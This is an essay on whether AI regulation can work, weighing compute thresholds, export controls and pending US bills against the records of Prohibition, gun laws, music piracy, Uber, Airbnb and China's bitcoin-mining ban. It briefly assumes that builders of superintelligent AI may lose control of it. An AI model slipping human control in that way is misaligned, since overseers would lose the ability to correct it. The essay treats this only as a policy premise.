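# Can AI be restrained by regulation? What the history of other technologies shows

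## What is the argument that regulating AI is futile?

Some opponents of regulation argue that governments cannot control how companies and individuals build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). They expect the people whom the rules most need to restrain, whether criminals, rival governments or reckless companies, to ignore the rules and build the technology anyway. Other objections are that the rules cost too much, protect large companies from small ones, or address exaggerated dangers, but a person can accept that the danger is real and still think regulation is futile. If the futility argument is right, it counts against every form of restraint, meaning any attempt to delay, limit or forgo a technology through law, treaty or social norm.

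Thomas L. Knapp, a libertarian columnist, made this argument in May 2026 in the Garrison Center's *AI Regulation*. He was responding to a news report that President Trump might require national-security vetting of every new AI model before its release. Knapp argued that someone will push AI to its limits whatever the law says: "It can happen. Therefore it will happen." If American researchers cannot legally do it, he wrote, Chinese researchers will. If the Chinese cannot, the Swiss will, and if every government forbids it, people who don't care about government rules will do it.

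The step from "can" to "will" is too quick to test as it stands. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI is possible, and some people, companies or states want it enough to build it.
2. Whatever rule a government adopts, some of them will disobey it or live beyond its reach. (These are the non-compliers.)
3. At least one non-complier has the means to build or obtain the technology.
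4. What that non-complier does will cause the harm that the rule's authors feared, about as soon and on about the same scale as if there were no rule.

Conclusion: the rule changes nothing that matters.

Hardly anyone disputes that some people will disobey rules on AI. The disagreement is about how, when and on what scale. Knapp relies on a saying by the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, that whatever can happen will happen if we make enough trials. But that depends on the number of trials, which rules try to reduce. Knapp addresses this by adding that if "we" do not make the trials, someone else will. This is a factual claim that when one laboratory stops, another takes up its work at roughly the same pace, and it may be true of only some technologies.

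### What the rules act on

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference. Rules on training are much easier to enforce than rules on inference, because training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips working together, which is hard to hide. Anyone with a copy of a finished model and the necessary hardware can run it in private.

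Both activities use compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Lawmakers like to measure models by compute because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This kind of cutoff, called a compute threshold, becomes outdated as algorithmic progress (better methods) lowers the compute that a given capability requires.

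A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

Regulation covers several instruments. A ban forbids an activity. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. A licence requirement forbids an activity until an authority gives permission, and compulsory vetting before release is similar. Disclosure duties allow the activity but require developers to report on it. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, though it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work that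 presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Liability lets victims sue after the event. The AI Agent Accountability Act would allow this when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hack someone's systems. All these bills were still proposals when the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed them in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An export control stops goods or services from reaching particular foreign buyers. A treaty binds states to one another and usually needs verification, meaning outside checks that each party complies.

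The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), but states have passed AI laws of their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and Connecticut added a broad AI statute in 2026. A presidential order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge such laws. The federal government also restricts exports of advanced chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The European Union has a general AI Act, and China has binding rules on deepfakes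 and on labelling AI-generated content.

### Four versions of the argument

Knapp's column moves quickly from China to Switzerland to people who ignore all rules. These opponents have different resources, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

The most familiar version is that people who intend fraud, sabotage or murder already break graver laws than any AI statute, so the rule restricts only harmless people. A variant concerns lax jurisdictions instead of individual lawbreakers. An essay at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, compares controlling AI with controlling money-laundering, where a worldwide financial sector helps criminals, spies and the very rich to avoid taxes. Proof that criminals depend on people who obey the law would count against the argument about criminals. If they use models and rented computers from legitimate companies, a rule on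 those suppliers also restricts the criminals. A fall in offences after a rule takes effect would also count against the argument, even if some offenders carried on.

One country's AI regulations do not bind its rivals. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" in September 2026. He was rejecting a call for a coordinated slowdown by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Several of Anthropic's competitors had backed the call. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. In a Chinese state newspaper's reply to Johnson's remarks, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) wrote that both sides of the American debate want to contain China.

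The rival-state version of the argument is weaker if the rival restrains itself, for its own reasons or under an agreement that others can verify, or if the rival's progress depends on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the second possibility. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models or reuse methods that American companies have already proved. Nobody can observe the second figure, and it could easily be off by months. But if even half of the difference is real, American restraint would slow Chinese progress to some extent.

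Another argument is that nobody can contain software. Files cost almost nothing to copy, and they cross borders unnoticed. The Washington Examiner's *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult — or Even Impossible*, from early 2024, points out that developers of open models could live anywhere and that anyone with internet access can modify a model after its release. It also cites American free-speech protection for computer code, but that is an obstacle to enacting a rule, not evidence that the rule would fail. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) calls it "futile" to hold developers liable for what others do with adapted versions of their work, because developers cannot control everyone who adapts it. Her argument concerns this form of liability and does not extend to every possible rule. Copying becomes a problem only once someone outside the developer's control has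 the model's weights, so the objection does not apply to rules on training or on the decision to publish, unless someone steals the weights first. The containment argument would also be weaker if published models quickly fell behind the most advanced ones, or if running the dangerous ones took hardware that few people own.

The broadest version of the argument holds that someone will build any technology with large enough benefits, without specifying who. Its general form is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 and which the start-up Mechanize echoes in an essay on the inevitability of automation. As the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it, humanity will eventually obtain every capability that physics allows, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". The conjecture sets no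 date. A machine that arrives in 2030 and one that arrives in 2130 both fit it, so no delay could refute it, and it gives legislators very little guidance. The claim that matters for policy is the stronger one that restraint never lasts long enough to be worthwhile. A single well-documented case of rules or norms holding back a feasible, valuable and wanted technology for decades would refute that claim, though showing that such cases are common would take many more.

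### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman sorted the standard objections to reform into three types in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture that became part of his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). The futility thesis is that a reform will leave everything important as it was. The perversity thesis is that it will produce the opposite of what its supporters want. The jeopardy thesis is that it may work but will endanger something valuable that society already has.

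A law that requires a licence to train frontier models would be futile if the same models still appeared at the same time with the same safeguards. It would be perverse if it increased the danger by driving out careful companies and leaving the field to careless ones. If it made AI safer but let China overtake the United States, the objection would be one of jeopardy. Much of what politicians say about China is of this last kind, because losing the lead would be a harm caused by the law and wouldn't prove that the law fails.

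The difference matters because the same evidence can support one objection and refute another. If a ban drives research into worse hands, that is a serious objection to the ban, but it also refutes the claim that the ban changed nothing. Hirschman observed that it is hard to argue futility and perversity at once, and that different critics generally make the two arguments. Knapp makes both. He says that AI will reach its limits regardless, and adds that people who are legally denied the most advanced AI will be more vulnerable to its dark sides. The two claims are compatible if the first is about whether the technology exists and the second is about who suffers from it, but then Knapp can no longer hold that regulation makes no difference.

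Futility alone is also a rather weak reason for inaction. In the review *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, Dunn (1991) noted that "this will achieve nothing" deters people much less than "this will certainly do harm". Opponents of AI rules therefore also need to argue that the rules would do harm, as Howell does by citing lost innovation and Johnson by citing the lost lead. Even a modest chance of success could justify a rule that has small drawbacks and might prevent very large harm.

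Hirschman's category does not fit the AI debate perfectly. His conservatives argued that the deep structures of society will not change, whereas the futility argument about AI is that the technology cannot be stopped from advancing. Dunn points to a closer match in the book's chapter on progressive rhetoric, the claim that it is futile to impede the march of history. Classifying an argument does not refute it, and *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that all three theses sometimes have evidence behind them but are often speculation.

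### Degrees of success

Knapp counts a rule as successful only if it stops everyone, everywhere, from building the technology, so one defiant laboratory is enough to make it a failure. Most laws are meant to achieve less, and a government might reasonably want at least three more limited results.

To succeed fully, the futility argument has to rule out partial effects of regulation as well as complete prevention. A rule can reduce the number of people who use a technology, even if it doesn't stop everyone. It can delay the technology, which gives other people time to prepare defences or test it. It can also make the technology safer without delaying it, which is the purpose of the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

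They also differ in practice. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models might keep those models from many thousands of amateurs but do nothing to stop a foreign army from training its own. A moratorium might delay the technology by five years but result in a worse form of it, because only secretive builders had kept working. ChinaTalk discusses a milder measure, under which American companies would keep building at full speed but hold each new model back longer for safety tests. Capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before, but the public, and anyone who wanted to misuse the models, would get access later.

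Each of these results depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. This makes it hard to show either that a rule worked or that it failed. A technology that was too expensive, or that few people wanted, might have stayed unbuilt anyway, so its absence doesn't show that a ban worked. A busy black market shows that a ban failed only if the legal market would have been no bigger.

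## Does a law fail because some people break it?

Every country that forbids theft still has thieves, but hardly anyone concludes that the law against theft is useless. Legislators expect disobedience, which is why they pay for police and courts. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit. He argued, broadly, that it should tolerate some, because preventing the last few would cost more than the harm they do.

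### How laws reduce what they cannot stop

Becker treats crime as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. The number of offences therefore depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment and other influences, such as how much the offender could earn lawfully. The number falls if either conviction becomes more likely or the punishment becomes larger.

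Suppose a company would gain $10 million by training an AI model without a required licence, and the fine is $50 million. If the chance of conviction is 10%, the expected fine is $5 million, so a company that cares only about money will break the law. If the chance is 30%, the expected fine is $15 million and the same company will comply, even though the offence is no harder to commit.

Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that offences fell as the probability of conviction or the severity of punishment rose, and that the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. This is a problem for AI rules because some violations would be hard to detect. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a report for the research group AI Impacts, points out that a nuclear power plant under construction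 is soon obvious, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

For Becker, the best policy is the one that minimises the total loss to society:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

D is the net damage that offences do, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of punishing them. The factor b is about zero for a fine, because someone else receives the money, and above one for prison. A government could reduce O almost at will by making conviction nearly certain and punishment worse than any gain, but at some point the extra policing and punishment would cost more than the damage they prevented. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, sums up the result as an "optimal amount of crime".

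Penalties do little to deter a terrorist who expects to die or a foreign government that no court can convict. But both still need money, equipment and skilled staff, and the banks, manufacturers and engineers who supply them usually have something to lose. In Becker's theory, good lawful earnings reduce crime, and few workers have better lawful earnings than AI researchers. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers among the people who could slow AI by withdrawing from it, whether out of conviction or in response to payment or public criticism. They could withdraw without any law, but a law gives the cautious ones a reason to refuse to take part.

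Disapproval can also do more damage than a fine. Korzekwa considers what would have happened if Pfizer had deliberately infected volunteers with covid to test its vaccine, in defiance of American regulators and medical ethics. He expects that the company would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. This is a guess, and he accepts that governments and companies do break norms when they think they can do it secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

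### "Criminals don't obey gun laws"

Opponents of gun control in the United States often say that criminals ignore gun laws, so the laws affect only law-abiding citizens. The Daily Beast's *The 3 Worst Arguments Against Gun Control* calls this "the futility argument" and attributes it to the National Rifle Association and its allies. A commentary at IVN, an American political news site, points out that nearly every law forbids something some people want to do, so expected disobedience can't be a reason to reject gun laws in particular.

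In *Gun Rights and Noncompliance*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) makes a more careful argument, which this reply does not refute. He says we should judge a law by whether things will improve when the people most likely to follow it do so and the others break it, never by whether it would be good if everyone followed it. He expects that under a complete ban on private guns, people who own guns for hunting or protection would give them up, while armed robbers would keep theirs or use the black market, as drinkers did when the United States banned alcohol. Since most killers already have criminal records, the ban would disarm the least dangerous owners and leave them more exposed to the rest. Huemer adds that Americans already had about 270 million guns, many of which would still work in a century. Open-weight AI models already in circulation are a similar stock.

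Hugh LaFollette had already answered part of this in *Gun Control* (2000). Criminals mostly steal their guns or get them from people who bought or stole them, and thieves take at least half a million guns a year. Restricting legal sales therefore reduces the number of guns that reach the illegal market and raises their price there. LaFollette expects this to matter most for teenagers, who have the least money and, he says, commit most of the deadly crimes. *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market* reports that a larger share of robberies involve guns where legal ownership is more common, which supports the link between the legal and illegal markets.

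*Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) examined how hard it was for criminals to get guns in Chicago, which had banned nearly all new handguns since 1982. Team member Sudhir Venkatesh interviewed gang members, thieves, gun brokers and other residents of a poor area on the city's South Side. Young gun owners had paid $250 to $400, typically for cheap pistols that mostly sold legally for $50 to $100. Brokers said that 30 to 40% of their attempted deals fell through. Of 17 regular thieves, only one claimed to be able to find a gun in less than a week. One youth had paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same sum bought 500 legally. Gangs were well placed to sell guns but mostly avoided it, because the police cracked down on any gang they linked to a gun, which threatened its much larger income from drugs.

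These costs are high for people who supposedly ignore the law, but many still got guns. Of the 190 young people outside gangs whom Venkatesh interviewed (not a random sample), 116 owned one. The handgun ban doesn't explain much of the costs either. Cook and colleagues found that it hadn't reduced gun ownership, and they think that policing and the existing scarcity of guns in the city were more important. The small size of the market also made guns harder to buy. They estimate that the area had no more than 1,400 gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 sales of cocaine. Cocaine was illegal too, but it had so many customers that dealers could work from regular street corners and build up reputations. A ban is therefore likely to obstruct a trade much more if it has few buyers and sellers.

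Some evidence suggests that certain gun laws also reduce deaths. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, reviewed 207 studies and became more confident that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides, though it says many areas still lack rigorous research. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports that killings of intimate partners appear to fall when states bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns, even though these are the very people who would ignore the ban if the slogan were right.

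Huemer's question is also the right one to ask about AI, but the answer may differ. His argument works only if the people who comply were nearly harmless to begin with. A law-abiding AI company could cause a disaster by accident, and if it is one of the few companies able to build the most dangerous systems, its compliance removes a large part of the danger.

### When one offender is enough

Gun deaths are mostly a cumulative harm, meaning one that grows with the number of people who do the forbidden thing. Pollution is also cumulative. If 90 out of 100 equally dirty factories stop discharging waste into a river, the pollution falls by about 90%. Becker's model assumes harm of this kind. A single-instance harm can occur in full once any one actor does the forbidden thing. If one release of an engineered virus would start a pandemic, stopping 99 of the 100 laboratories that intend to release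 it would not prevent the pandemic.

Korzekwa thinks that AI may be like the virus. He argues that the risks of past technologies mostly grew in proportion to how much people built, so someone who worries about nuclear waste will probably think two power plants are about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Even if norms and regulation restrained AI as successfully as they have restrained nuclear power, he writes, that "still will not be adequate". This is a much better argument for futility than the slogan about criminals, because it is consistent with the fact that laws deter people and raise their costs.

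But the same fact can support a stricter law. In Becker's formula, more damaging offences justify more spending on prevention, and LaFollette argues that the prospect of grave and widespread harm can justify restrictions even when the evidence is only moderate. A strict enough law may still not be possible.

The value of partial compliance also depends on how likely each offender is to cause the harm. Suppose a hundred developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a global disaster. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of real risks. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 90 of the developers obey a new law and become perfectly safe, while the other ten carry on as before, the yearly risk falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. It would take ten years for the cumulative risk from those ten to reach the 63%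 that all hundred posed in a single year.

The table varies the number of developers who remain dangerous and how dangerous each of them is.

| Dangerous developers | Yearly chance of disaster for each | Yearly risk overall | Average wait for a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 10.5 years |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 50% | almost 100% | 1 year |
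| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 1 year |

A lot depends on who disobeys. If the ten are five times as dangerous as the others were, perhaps because they are reckless or because they work in secret and get no outside advice, the yearly risk is 40% and the cumulative risk reaches 63% in about two years. If they are ten times as dangerous, the law no longer reduces the risk. Huemer's objection would apply fully if the 90 who complied had never been dangerous, because the whole 63% would then have come from the ten and the law would change nothing.

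The assumption that the 90 become perfectly safe is also generous. If they only halve their risk, the yearly total is still about 42%. Real developers would not be independent of one another either. If they all used the same flawed method, they might all fail for the same reason at the same time. In the extreme case, a hundred developers would be no more dangerous than one, and the yearly risk would be 1% with or without the law.

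Even in the favourable case, a risk of 10% a year adds up to near certainty over a century. The law provides a delay of about nine years on average, which is much more valuable if people use it to bring the last ten developers under control.

Grace complains that people who worry about AI often dismiss gains of this size. By her account, which she admits may well be unfair, they think a regulation that won't stop every dangerous project is worthless, and a delay that can't last forever is no delay at all. She replies that the real world often comes down to "actual finite quantities", and that the economic pressure to build a technology is finite too. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

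The example supports Grace when each developer is unlikely to cause a disaster. A law that stops only 90 of 100 developers still cuts the yearly risk by more than four-fifths. But when each developer has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, one is almost certain within a year whether there are 100 developers or ten. So people who believe that anyone who builds a superintelligent AI will probably lose control of it are not making the mistake Grace describes. On their assumptions, compliance by most developers is worth very little unless it also slows down the ones who refuse. The bottom row of the table assumes that the remaining ten can already build the system. If they had relied on the other 90 for research, trained staff or equipment, they might need years to build it alone, and they couldn't cause the disaster before then.

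## What happened when people adopted banned products and services anyway?

Millions of ordinary people have openly disobeyed some bans, and companies have advertised products and services that broke others. Cases like these are where we would most expect restraint to be futile.

### Alcohol in the United States

From January 1920 the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Americans broke this law on a huge scale and barely hid it, and alcohol was easy to get in most of the country. The history *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes illegal bars, smugglers, home-made gin and a trade in adulterated spirits, some of them poisonous.

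Nobody kept sales figures for illegal alcohol during Prohibition, so economists have had to estimate consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, including cirrhosis deaths and arrests for drunkenness. They concluded that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed within several years to 60–70%. These indicators are imperfect because arrests depend on how strict the police are, and poisonous liquor can kill people who drink very little. But if the estimate is roughly right, Americans were still drinking about a third less than before under Prohibition, which has become the standard example of a futile law.

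It is less clear that the law kept drinking down. Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption barely changed immediately after Prohibition was repealed in 1933, and took about another decade to return to its old level. If the ban had still been reducing drinking, consumption should have risen quickly after repeal, although the Depression may have prevented this by leaving people with little to spend.

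Jeffrey Miron's later work found smaller effects from Prohibition. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, found that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggests that demand may not have responded much to price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much. He finds some support in the data for the last explanation. Bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations, which would have offset some of the cost of hiding. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates across states and estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%, while bans by individual states had hardly any effect.

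These results conflict less than they seem to. The 1991 figures compare drinking under Prohibition with drinking before it, whereas the later papers try to isolate the law's effect. Cirrhosis was already declining before 1920, possibly in part because of earlier federal restrictions, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. A 10–20% cut in cirrhosis is a real benefit, but a small one for a constitutional ban that put many people in prison and gave criminals a large market. Voters and politicians decided that the ban wasn't worth keeping. After repeal, the states regulated alcohol through licences, taxes and, in some places, state-owned shops.

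### Music and films

Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs directly from one another's computers, using a central index the company kept of who had which song. Record companies sued, a court ordered Napster to block their music, and it shut down in July 2001. Its users moved to services such as Kazaa, which worked without a central index.

The record companies had no index left to close, so they sued the users. They filed suits against 261 people on 8 September 2003, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2008), a digital-rights group that opposed the campaign. By EFF's count, the companies had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people within five years. All About Jazz's *Copyright Lawsuits Plummet in Aftermath of RIAA Campaign* gives a lower figure of about 18,000 people.

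The lawsuits seem to have frightened a lot of people at first. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of American internet users who downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. That was a drop from about 35 million people to 18 million, according to Mark's *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads* (2004). A fifth of those who carried on said they did so less often because of the suits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004). Some of the drop may not be real, because people are less likely to admit to a stranger on the telephone that they do something others are being sued for. Apple had also opened its online music shop that April, which gave downloaders a cheap legal alternative just as the lawsuits were coming.

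The fear of legal action probably didn't last. The industry brought 30,000 cases over five years, but there were some 18 to 35 million downloaders, so each had roughly a one in a thousand chance of hearing from a lawyer, which is a very weak deterrent once the publicity fades. By October 2008 each side was claiming to be winning (Gain, 2008, *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation*). EFF said that the campaign had not made "a dent in unauthorized file-sharing". That December the industry announced that it would scale down the suits, and it turned to internet providers, which would warn customers whom the industry suspected of copying. This was less of a change than the press suggested, because providers had been sending such warnings for years (Intellectual Property Watch, 2008, *RIAA To Scale Down US Copyright Litigation*).

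For films and television, British courts instead ordered internet providers to block particular pirate sites. Brett Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who hadn't, across three rounds of blocking. The first round, in 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, then the dominant site, and had little effect on legal viewing. Danaher, Smith and Telang explained in a summary of the research that its users went to other pirate sites or got round the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a connection comes from. But when providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, the affected users pirated less and used paid legal services 7–12% more. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had a similar effect.

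People can easily replace one blocked site, but if dozens disappear together, they have to find another that works and learn to use it, and some decide to pay instead. The study followed users for only three months after each round of blocking, as Advanced Television's *Study* (2020) notes, so the effect may have faded as they found new sites. Smith, Danaher and Telang also warn in *Website Blocking Revisited* that further blocks may achieve less, because the remaining pirates may be more scattered or less willing to pay. Later research, described in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, found that blocking reduced internet traffic but raised television viewing only marginally.

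Whether people give up piracy also depends on what they can buy instead. Napster's users wanted immediate access to almost any song, which no shop sold in 2001. Spotify, which launched in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011, offered it free with advertisements or for a monthly fee of about the price of one album. Worldwide revenue from recorded music began to grow steadily again in the mid-2010s after a long decline, and subscriptions provided most of the growth. It is hard to say how much of this came from former pirates, but streaming gave people a reason to stop pirating that lawsuits could not. The threat of piracy had probably also made record companies more willing to license their catalogues cheaply.

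### Taxis and spare rooms

Uber broke the rules under its own name, unlike drinkers and downloaders, who were anonymous. It began in San Francisco in 2010, and within months regulators ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. Uber dropped the word "cab" from its name and carried on. In many other cities it also launched first and argued about the law later, once it had passengers and drivers who would complain if officials shut it down. In 2013 California created a new legal category for such companies, requiring them to have insurance and check drivers' criminal records, and many other places followed.

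In this case, Uber's defiance let it escape the limits on taxi numbers, though it accepted safety rules in exchange. Defiance failed in France, where Uber suspended UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers, in July 2015 after police had detained two of its executives.

Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to visitors, had similar success in New York for about a decade. A state law in force from 2011 banned stays of under 30 days in apartment buildings unless the permanent resident was present. The travel-news site Skift reported in 2013 that Airbnb had not changed its listing policy and that thousands of listings were illegal. Hosts could be fined, but they didn't have to register, so the city had to find them one at a time. When tenants listed apartments illegally, landlords often paid the fines, according to The Real Deal's *“Airbnbust” rocks New York’s short-term rental landscape*.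 City officials estimate that by 2018 as many as 18,000 homes were being used as illegal short-term rentals.

New York City passed Local Law 18 in 2022. The law left most of the underlying restrictions alone but changed who had to enforce them. Hosts must now register with the city, and booking companies must check the registration before processing a payment. The Broadsheet's *Prevalence of Short-Term Rentals in Lower Manhattan Drops as New Law Takes Effect* reported that Airbnb sued, but a court dismissed the case and the law took effect in September 2023. Hell Gate's *Can NYC Airbnb Law Bring Down Rents* cites data showing that listings for short stays fell immediately. Skift's *Takeaways From NYC's Near-Ban on Airbnb* (2024) reported that Airbnb had 83% fewer of these listings in July 2024 than a year earlier. Airbnb puts the fall at about 92%. The company had no reason to exaggerate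 the city's success, and the speed of the fall makes another cause unlikely.

Some illegal rentals continue, but the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host Legal Short-Term Rentals* (2026) quotes the office's director as saying that the problem is now small enough for inspectors to handle directly. Booking companies screen out most illegal rentals, so inspectors can pursue the rest. Two-thirds of the summonses went to companies that owned the properties, and the office has begun to revoke registrations that people got by lying.

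People obeyed the law, but it may have delivered little of the cheaper housing its supporters promised. Airbnb's *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* says that vacancy rates have not changed and rents are still rising, while visitors pay more for hotels. Airbnb has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it may well be right. By its own figures, its listings had made up less than 1% of the city's homes, so returning them to ordinary tenants could hardly transform the market. Hotels clearly gained, with revenue per available room rising by 10.1% in the first half of 2024, compared with 2.5% in the other large American hotel markets.

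### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin, a digital currency, relies on computers around the world that compete to solve numerical puzzles by guessing. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared record and receives new coins. Engineers measure this process, called mining, by the hashrate, or guesses per second. Mining uses so much electricity that miners go wherever power is cheap. In September 2019, about three-quarters of the world's recorded mining was in China.

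The Chinese government ordered a crackdown on virtual currency mining in mid-2021. In September it prohibited new mining projects, cut off financial support for them and forbade power companies to supply miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Local governments' records on saving energy would depend partly on how well they enforced the ban. In November officials said they would focus on industrial mining and mining by state-owned organisations, and were considering punitive electricity prices for people who mined on cheap household rates, according to China Daily.

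China's ban at first appeared to be a total success. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the world's hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share just before the ban, and that China's recorded share fell to zero in July and August. In September, China's recorded share was back at 22%.

Both numbers are less precise than they look. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate each country's share from the internet addresses of miners who connect to a few mining pools, groups that combine their computers and split the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that these pools cover only about a third of the world's hashrate, and that a miner using a VPN appears to be in another country, which inflates the shares of Germany and Ireland. Nobody could have built hidden sites on such a scale within a month, so the Centre's *Bitcoin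 mining* (2022) concludes that many Chinese miners had probably kept going behind foreign addresses, then gained enough confidence to use Chinese ones. But false addresses can't change the world total, so the fall in June was real, and many machines must have stopped for at least a few weeks.

An unnamed industry insider told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in November 2021 that 80–90% of China's virtual currency mining capacity had closed or moved abroad (*China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining to achieve carbon neutrality*). The Cambridge figures imply a smaller cut. They put China's hashrate in January 2021 at about 57 exahashes per second, or 38% of the world's 149 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). In September it was still 30, slightly over half the January level.

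Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, publishes more recent estimates on its data site, Hashrate Index. The 2025 and 2026 editions of *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026) both rank China third in the world, after the United States and Russia.

| Date | China's estimated share of world hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
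| Just before the 2021 ban | roughly 38% | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021 | 0% (probably false) | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

China's share fell from 21% in January 2022 to 12% in mid-2026, but its computing power grew from about 40 exahashes per second to about 115. Newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so electricity use may not have tripled. Even so, that is a lot of equipment to be running five years into a ban. Small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid help miners hide. Industry sources told The Energy Mag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that brokers were shipping batches of machines to Xinjiang, in China's far west, but the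 magazine could not confirm where the machines were operating.

Enforcement still has some effect. Between late 2025 and mid-2026 China's hashrate fell by about a fifth, from 145 to 115 exahashes per second, while the world's fell by about 9%. A low bitcoin price was driving miners out of business everywhere, but Philpot attributes part of the Chinese decline to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. The first ban had evidently left some projects running. In February 2026 the government issued another notice, which kept the ban and said that existing projects would be terminated, according to Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation, stablecoins and other virtual currency activities*.

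Worldwide, the ban did much more to move bitcoin mining than to reduce it. By December 2021 the world's hashrate had almost regained its earlier level, and in February 2022 it set a record. The American share rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. China had said it wanted to save energy and cut carbon emissions. It probably did reduce its own, but the Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban made bitcoin's global environmental impact worse. The ban may therefore have been perverse, in Hirschman's sense, as climate policy.

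A government may also exempt itself from its own ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose by about 20% in one quarter. According to Philpot, the state does most of the country's mining and cracks down on private miners who draw on the household grid.

### Mass demand and the companies in the middle

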